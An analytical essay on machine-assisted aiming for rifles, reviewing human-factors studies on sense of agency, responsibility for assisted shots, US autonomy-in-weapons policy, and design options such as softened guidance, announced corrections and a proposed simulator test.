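The cadets in this experiment could only attack or not attack, and they did not aim anything. Most earlier research on machines and moral decisions has a similar limit, according to *Robots in the moral loop*, because it used short interactions and dilemmas with no intermediate choices. A soldier with a rifle, by contrast, can often wait for a better view. If the result carries over to sights, even a simple aiming mark might make soldiers feel that a shot was less their own doing, and perhaps take less care over a doubtful target.

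### Who answers for an assisted shot

Feeling less responsible doesn't make a person less responsible. Much of the philosophical debate about responsibility concerns machines that act alone. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* presented 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany with a story in which an aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either an experienced human or an AI that could make its own decisions. When the AI flies the aircraft, no human pilot chose to commit the crime. With an assisted rifle, a person pressed the trigger, and others could easily blame that person for everything that followed.

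Suppose a soldier presses the trigger with an enemy in view, and the system delays the shot until the aim crosses the permitted area. Half a second later, a civilian steps into the line of fire just as the aim reaches that area, and the weapon fires. The soldier's decision was defensible when they pressed the trigger, but the scene had changed by the time the weapon fired. Their share of the blame depends on whether they could have seen the civilian in time and stopped the shot by releasing the trigger. If they could, the delay also gave them a chance to cancel the shot, which an ordinary rifle doesn't offer once it has fired.

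A soldier is less responsible if the machine shifts the aim from the chosen target to a bystander without warning. Most of the responsibility then falls on the people who designed, tested and issued the system, unless the soldier knew about the fault and used the system in a crowd anyway. Responsibility is less clear when a soldier follows a wrong aiming mark. The soldier could have ignored it but may have had no reason to, because a wrong mark can look exactly like a right one.

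Fear of blame could also distort soldiers' decisions when they disagree with the computed aim point. If a soldier overrides it and hits a bystander, an investigator will ask why they ignored the machine, while a soldier who follows a wrong point has an excuse. Soldiers who expect this might defer to the machine more often than its accuracy justifies, and their deference would look like acceptance. None of the studies of soldiers described here tested for this effect.

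### US policy on human judgement

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department also expects anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A commander who sends soldiers out with a faulty system could therefore share responsibility for what it does.

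It is unclear how far the directive applies to a rifle sight. The Pentagon exempts unguided munitions, which would include ordinary bullets, but that doesn't obviously exempt a system that controls when a rifle can fire them. The Pentagon sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous, and semi-autonomous roughly matches "human in the loop", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. If the directive covers a sight that withholds the shot, the sight would probably count as semi-autonomous, because the soldier selects the target and presses the trigger.

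On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked in a letter to the defence secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including any caused by an AI's targeting recommendations. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command. The deadline passed in early September, but there appears to be no public record of a new directive.

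The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what human judgement would look like. If a weapon delays firing until the aim improves, the soldier decides whom to shoot but not exactly when, and the bill's wording leaves open whether that would meet the requirement.

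## Design choices that preserve accuracy and control

Engineers who want operators to keep their own judgement have to decide, among other things, how hard the machine pushes, who sets that strength, when the machine acts and whether it gives notice. Researchers have tested all of these choices, but mostly with volunteers and in tasks where the machine had the right target.

### Softening the push

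Weaker help usually restores some of the feeling of control but reduces accuracy somewhat. *SoftNash* presents a way to weaken virtual fixtures with apparently little loss of accuracy. Virtual fixtures are forces that guide a person's hand along a path or keep it out of a forbidden area.

The method treats the person and the machine as players in a game, in which each picks the action that keeps its own costs lowest given what the other does. The machine's costs normally include its distance from the target and its own effort. SoftNash adds a charge for pushing differently from the person, and a number called softness (τ) sets how heavy the charge is. In one dimension, with the other settings chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the machine's cheapest push is:

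push = (stiff push + τ × person's command) ÷ (1 + τ)

The stiff push is the force the machine would apply without the charge. Suppose it is 4 newtons to the left, while the person is commanding 1 newton to the right. At a softness (τ) of 0, the machine pushes left with the full 4 newtons. At a softness of 2, it pushes left with (4 − 2) ÷ 3 = 0.67 newtons. If the person were commanding 1 newton to the left instead, the machine would push left with (4 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2 newtons, three times as hard. This is the blending rule with α = 1 ÷ (1 + τ), except that it sets only the machine's push, and the person's own force is added to that.

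Twelve people tried the method with a pen-shaped handle, following a point that moved in three dimensions for 60 seconds in each of eight modes:

| Mode | Average tracking error | Agency (out of 7) | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic stiff guidance | about 9 mm | 2.05 | 44.0 |
| Softness 0 | about 9 mm | 2.68 | 43.9 |
| Softness 1 | about 9 mm | 3.68 | 32.5 |
| Softness 2 | about 9 mm | 5.39 | 26.8 |
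| Softness 3 | about 9 mm | 5.28 | 35.4 |
| Softness 5 | about 11 mm | 5.66 | 44.7 |
| Softness 8 | about 14 mm | 6.18 | 57.8 |
| No help | about 15 mm | 6.37 | 65.0 |

At a softness of 2, people regained about three quarters of the agency they had lost under classic guidance, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Twelve people are too few to show that accuracy was equal, but the loss at a softness of 8 was large enough to detect. Workload was also lowest at 2. People had to push against stiffer guidance, and they had to do more of the tracking themselves when it was softer.

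The researchers also combined accuracy and lack of conflict into a single score from 0 to 1. Softness 2 scored highest (0.891), but no help (0.831) scored higher than classic guidance (0.761). Giving no help creates no conflict, so it automatically receives half of the score. The researchers counted any work the machine did against the hand's movement as conflict, including useful resistance to a jerk away from the target. A designer who tuned a sight to minimise conflict could therefore remove the corrections that operators need most.

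The machine always had the exact position of the point, so the experiment tested only execution conflicts. In a judgement conflict, a softer correction is easier to resist, whether it is right or wrong. The best setting probably also depends on the task, since in the earlier joystick experiment participants' sense of control fell only near full automation.

### Letting operators set the level

Collier and colleagues gave 24 people a dial for setting a robot arm's assistance level. Participants could turn the dial at any time as they steered the arm to a thin bottle or a golf ball on a tee. It started at 0.5 in every trial. The average level was at or close to 0.5 in 53.6 percent of the 192 trials, much more often than it was near full or at zero. In two thirds of the trials, participants never changed the level once the trial was under way.

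Some participants may have wanted half-strength help, but Collier and colleagues suspect that the starting value influenced them and that turning the dial took too much attention away from the arm. Whoever chooses the default may therefore be choosing the level for most operators. Fine adjustments would add little, because most participants could distinguish levels that differed by 0.2 but not by 0.1.

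People tended to feel more in control on trials where the arm took a longer route (a correlation of 0.52), which were typically trials with little help. But these ratings came from a separate part of the study, in which the researchers set the level of help and participants had no dial. The study therefore doesn't show whether letting people choose the level protects their feeling of control. The forecasting experiments with adjustable models give some reason to think that this choice would increase acceptance.

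Collier and colleagues also propose that a machine could estimate loss of control as it happens by measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. If a person pushes the joystick straight ahead while the robot's goal lies 60 degrees to the left, an equal blend (α = 0.5) sends the arm 30 degrees to the left, and an α of 0.8 sends it about 49 degrees. Larger angles went with lower ratings of control. But the angle grows with α, so it may have predicted the ratings only because more assistance both increased the angle and lowered the ratings. The angle is also the same whether the person's command was a slip or a deliberate choice.

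A marksman can't turn a dial in the half second before a shot, so a more practical control for a sight is probably a switch with two or three clearly different settings. The operator would choose one beforehand to suit the conditions.

### Choosing which decisions to automate

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) varied which parts of the task the machine took over. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each directing a robot, and had ten minutes to get the right food and drink to both people. They chose between two options by imagining a movement, which a program classified as left or right from their brain signals. If the program misread them, they could clench their jaw to switch to the other option.

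In assisted teleoperation, people drove the robot with their gaze, looked at an object to select it, and used brain signals to choose what to do with it. In shared autonomy, they only looked at a destination, and the robot drove there by itself. In full automation, they used brain signals to pick a food and a drink, and the robot did everything else.

| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
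|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |

People generally preferred full automation, which they found easier and less work. Douglas and colleagues conclude that shared autonomy preserved the sense of agency, but the evidence is weak. Agency ratings tended to be higher under shared autonomy than under full automation, but neither this difference (p = 0.065) nor the difference in success was significant.

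A pair failed if it ran out of time or if a robot delivered the wrong item. No pair ran out of time under full automation, so all five failures presumably happened because a robot delivered the wrong item. The equivalent in aiming is a correction that moves quickly and smoothly to the wrong target.

Cancelling may have prevented many more such mistakes. In tests, the program classified brain signals correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Full automation needed four of these choices per pair. At 59 percent accuracy, all four would be right only 12 percent of the time (0.59⁴), yet two thirds of the pairs succeeded. The live system waited for three matching readings in a row, which must have helped. But people could also see a wrong choice on the screen and cancel it by clenching their jaw, a signal the program recognised 96 percent of the time. The published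 results don't count the cancellations, so this explanation is an inference.

Shared autonomy also benefited from letting people select objects with their gaze, which the system read more reliably than their brain signals. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that full automation might have done better with eye tracking. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using the most reliable signal for important choices than for any particular level of automation. For a sight, the equivalent might be to have the operator confirm the target with a button, so that the program doesn't have to infer it from a shaky crosshair.

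### Moving the hand at the right moment

*Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) measured how long an electrical muscle stimulator, like the one that helps people catch a falling ruler, should wait before it acts. Twelve people tapped a screen with their ring finger as soon as a target appeared. On each of 50 taps, the device stimulated the finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. They then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

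When the pulse came as the target appeared, people tapped faster than an unaided human could and gave an average rating of 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, the average rating was 6.81, but the device no longer made people faster. Between these extremes, taps up to 80 milliseconds earlier than a person's usual reaction had an average rating of 5.13, while taps 160 milliseconds earlier averaged 1.89.

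The researchers chose a gain of 80 milliseconds as the best compromise. With a usual reaction time of 280 milliseconds, and 40 milliseconds between the pulse and the tap, the device has to fire 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 milliseconds after the target appears. The paper's subtitle calls this acceleration "without compromising agency", which is too strong, because agency at this gain is only about halfway up the scale on the researchers' fitted curve.

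In a second experiment, 12 new people rated their feeling of control higher with the delayed pulse than with a pulse at the target's appearance, but lower than when they tapped by themselves. When Kasahara and colleagues asked people to relax and let the device tap for them, the average rating dropped to 1.1, although the timing was the same. Good timing preserved the feeling of control only when people were trying to make the same movement.

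Participants in those experiments had no choice about whether to tap. In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced a choice by asking 12 people to tap for a green light and hold still for a red one. One device stimulated the finger at a fixed delay, averaging 179 milliseconds, regardless of the light's color. Another detected electrical activity in the person's own muscle, which begins shortly before the finger moves, and then made the muscle contract faster than it would have by itself.

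| | Fixed delay | Triggered by the person's muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Agency on green (out of 7) | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Agency on red (out of 7) | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Correct responses | 50.4% | 89.2% |
| Average reaction on green | 232 ms | 242 ms |

With the fixed delay, people could rarely stop their finger from tapping on red. Some gave up trying, and one stopped paying attention. The muscle-triggered device was slightly slower, but it was still faster than the 258 milliseconds people had averaged in practice without stimulation, and it let them decide whether to tap. In a simpler test with no red light, it made people about 23 milliseconds faster.

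This clearly shows that a machine can speed up an action without choosing it. But an error rate of about one trial in ten would be far too high for a weapon, and Tanaka and colleagues attribute those errors to the device activating when it shouldn't have. The device would also speed up an involuntary twitch and give users less time to stop if they changed their minds just after the muscle became active.

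Preserving people's feeling of control may improve their skill as well as their comfort. *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, 2021) reports that people reacted 8.1 milliseconds faster directly after such training, with the device removed, though this gain is tiny.

### Announcing the next correction

Operators can object to a correction in advance only if they know it is coming. Le Goff and colleagues ran two experiments in which people supervised simulated air traffic and received messages about what the system was about to do. The messages improved both performance and acceptance of the system. These participants had more information than players in the game studies, who learned that help existed but not when it would act.

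Someone who is aiming may not notice messages that a supervisor would have time to read. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), people used two handles to control a pair of robot arms while watching the work on a camera display. They concentrated so hard on the display that they overlooked pop-up messages announcing that the robot was about to help, and some briefly struggled against the help when it began.

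The system must therefore announce a correction where the operator is already looking, or through touch in the operator's hand. The arrowheads in the F-16 are a good model because a pilot can read them at a glance. A sight could likewise show the corrected aim point briefly before pulling the aim toward it.

People take about a quarter of a second to react to even a perfect visual cue, and longer if they have to decide between responses. In a quarter of a second, a target moving at 5 metres per second travels 1.25 metres. Announcements therefore suit slow corrections or a change of target better than steadying a hand. An operator who sees the machine's aim point early may also adopt it without finishing their own judgement, a risk that Le Goff and colleagues' supervision task wasn't designed to test.

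### Adapting to the operator's emotional state

In the robot-arm study, Liang and colleagues wanted the robot to help only when people were struggling. Their program estimated a person's emotional state from facial video, heart signals and arm movements. If it detected frustration, fatigue, stress or sadness continuously for one second, the robot took over one of the two arm pairs and moved it to an object, while the person kept control of the other.

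Of the thirty participants, ten had no help, ten had help that responded to the geometry of the task, and ten had emotion-based help. Afterwards, they labelled their own states while watching recordings of themselves.

| | No help | Geometry-based help | Emotion-based help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused or happy | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Frustrated, tired, stressed or sad | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
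| Overall control (out of 10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Share of the hardest task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |

The higher control ratings are notable because the robot sometimes took an arm away from the operator entirely. But each group had only ten people, and the researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. The group with emotion-based help also completed the least of the hardest task, putting test tubes in a rack.

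The program's emotion estimates are unlikely to have produced the benefit. They matched people's own labels only 25.9 percent of the time. Operators spent most of the task focused, so a program that always answered "focused" would probably have scored much better. The emotion-based help also left people in negative states slightly more often than the geometry-based help did, although it was meant to reduce them. Differences between the groups, or in how often the robot stepped in, could explain the results just as easily.

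Even with better sensors, stress would be a poor trigger for automated help because the system could not tell what caused it. A marksman whose hand is tiring might welcome more help, but one who is tense because they have just noticed a child near the target would be at a very bad time for a machine to take over. Adapting to an operator's usual style can also make a correction more acceptable without making it right.

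### Feeling in control without being in control

All of these designs try to protect the feeling of control, but a designer can raise that feeling without giving the operator more control. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked 24 people to press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. In 90 of every 105 trials, the computer stopped the circle regardless of the key. The researchers had told people this would happen in some trials, but not which ones.

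In half of the automatic trials in one block, the circle flashed white when the person pressed the key. The flash did not affect where the circle stopped, but people rated their control over the stop at 6.08 out of 10 with the flash and 5.82 without it. Ratings averaged 6.80 in trials where the key worked, so the flash made up about a quarter of the difference. Flashes at random moments lowered the ratings, which suggests that people were responding to the link between the flash and their key press, not just to a bright signal. In a second experiment with 24 new people, ratings were again higher with the flash (5.51 against 5.07). When people always stopped the circle themselves, the flash made no detectable difference.

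Nakashima and Kumada also found that the flash increased the feeling of control most in people who felt they had lost the most control to automation. This may be an artefact, because they calculated both the loss and the gain by subtracting the same rating, the one for automatic trials without a flash. Anyone who rated those trials low by chance would appear to have lost more and gained more, even if the flash affected everyone equally.

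The effect is small, but it would be easy to build into a product. For example, a gun control could click each time the gunner nudged it, even when the software discarded the input.

A harmless click could prevent accidents if it kept operators alert. People who feel uninvolved may stop paying attention and then be slow to take over when the automation fails. The participant who stopped paying attention to the forced taps is a small example, and the cadets who felt less responsible with an AI adviser raise a similar worry. So far this benefit is only a hope, since Nakashima and Kumada measured ratings and didn't test whether the flash made anyone more attentive.

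The argument against giving operators a false sense of control is that they need to know what depends on them to judge when to step in. A gunner who believes they steered the gun onto a target has less reason to check whether the software selected it. Nakashima and Kumada themselves warn of careless behaviour and accidents, and of designers deceiving operators. A false sense of control could also distort the inquiry after a wrong shot. The gunner might sincerely report having aimed there and accept blame for a target the software selected, which would benefit the manufacturer.

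Telling operators about the system may not be enough to prevent this. The participants knew the computer often stopped the circle, but the flash still raised their ratings. They might have responded differently if they had known the flash was irrelevant, but a busy operator could easily forget this.

When the operator is responsible for the result, the case against creating a false feeling of control seems stronger. The benefit is unproven, and designers can pursue it honestly. For example, a sight could click only when it registers an override, so the click would strengthen the operator's feeling of control only when they had some.

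The other designs can also be judged by whether the operator's feeling of control matches their actual control. A softer push gives the operator more influence over the movement, so a stronger feeling of control is justified. Muscle stimulation at a fixed delay is more ambiguous, because the device causes a tap that the person was about to make anyway. On the red-light trials, people's ratings of control fell sharply when the device overruled them, so their feeling was fairly accurate. It would be much less accurate if a sight moved the aim to another target and the operator still felt that they had chosen it.

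### A test with deliberate disagreements

None of these experiments shows which design works best for a skilled operator who disagrees with the machine. Finding out would take a simulator, experienced shooters and deliberately created disagreements.

In *Whose touch is this?*, a study of muscle stimulation, Tajima, Nishida and colleagues (2022) examined situations in which the computer's and the user's intentions conflict. They distinguished joint success, joint failure, forced success and forced failure, according to what the person and the machine each do. In a shooting test, a forced success would be a shot that the machine moved from the wrong target to the right one, and a forced failure would be a shot that it moved from the right target to the wrong one.

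Researchers can create trials in which the machine is right and others in which the shooter is right by giving the two different information. They could show a decoy that looks convincing to the shooter but let the simulated sensor recognize it as a decoy. In other trials, they could tell the shooter over the radio that the real target has moved behind a certain wall, and leave that out of the software. They can do the same for aim points by giving the machine an accurate wind reading in some trials and a faulty one in others. Most of the session should consist of ordinary trials, in which the shooter and the machine have the same target and the machine only steadies the aim, because otherwise the shooters would soon expect a trick.

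The researchers also need to know which target each shooter had chosen before the machine intervened. The shooter could press a button to identify the target when the scene appears. Doing so might make people more stubborn about their choice, so on half of the trials the researchers should skip this step and infer the choice from the first part of the movement.

Each shooter would use several versions of the sight in random order. These should include no help, a displayed mark, a stiff pull, a soft pull, and a soft pull with an announcement. Every version should have the same time limit, so that nobody mistakes the benefit of slowing down for the benefit of the help. Another version could add a meaningless click to the stiff pull, provided the researchers explained it afterwards.

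As an invented example, suppose each version produces 100 disagreements over the target, with the machine right in 60 and the shooter right in 40:

| Version | Right corrections overridden | Wrong corrections overridden | Right target hit | Felt control (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff pull | 10% | 20% | 54 + 8 = 62 | 3 |
| Stiff pull with click | 10% | 20% | 54 + 8 = 62 | 4 |
| Soft pull | 25% | 80% | 45 + 32 = 77 | 5 |

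Someone who always followed the machine would hit the right target 60 times, so shooters can hardly use what they know with the stiff pull. With the soft pull, they lose more of the right corrections but hit the right target much more often, because they can override the wrong ones. The click makes shooters feel more in control and changes nothing else. If the session also included 400 shots without disagreement, 380 of them successful in every version, the overall hit rates would be 88.4 percent for the stiff pull and 91.4 percent for the soft one. Reporting only those totals would make the designs look almost equal.

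Shooters should rate their control and responsibility after individual shots, before they learn the result, because knowing they succeeded could raise their ratings. Researchers can then compare the ratings with actual control, which the simulator could measure by replaying each shot with the shooter's input redirected to a different target. If the simulated shot still hit the original target, the shooter did not control which target was hit, even if they felt that they did. The replay would be approximate, since a live shooter reacts to the machine's movements.

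The main difficulty is the number of shots needed. If a shooter faces ten wrong corrections with one version and overrides half of them, the standard error of the override rate is about 16 percentage points. If wrong corrections come once in every 25 shots, even those ten require 250 shots per version. The researchers could make wrong corrections more common, but shooters might then become unusually suspicious of the machine. A reasonable compromise would be to test many shooters over several days and vary how often the machine is wrong, to see whether their override rates change.

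On the last day, the shooters could choose whether to leave each version of the sight on for a round that earns them money. Their choices would show acceptance more directly than a questionnaire, and the record of their overrides would show whether they were right to accept the sight.
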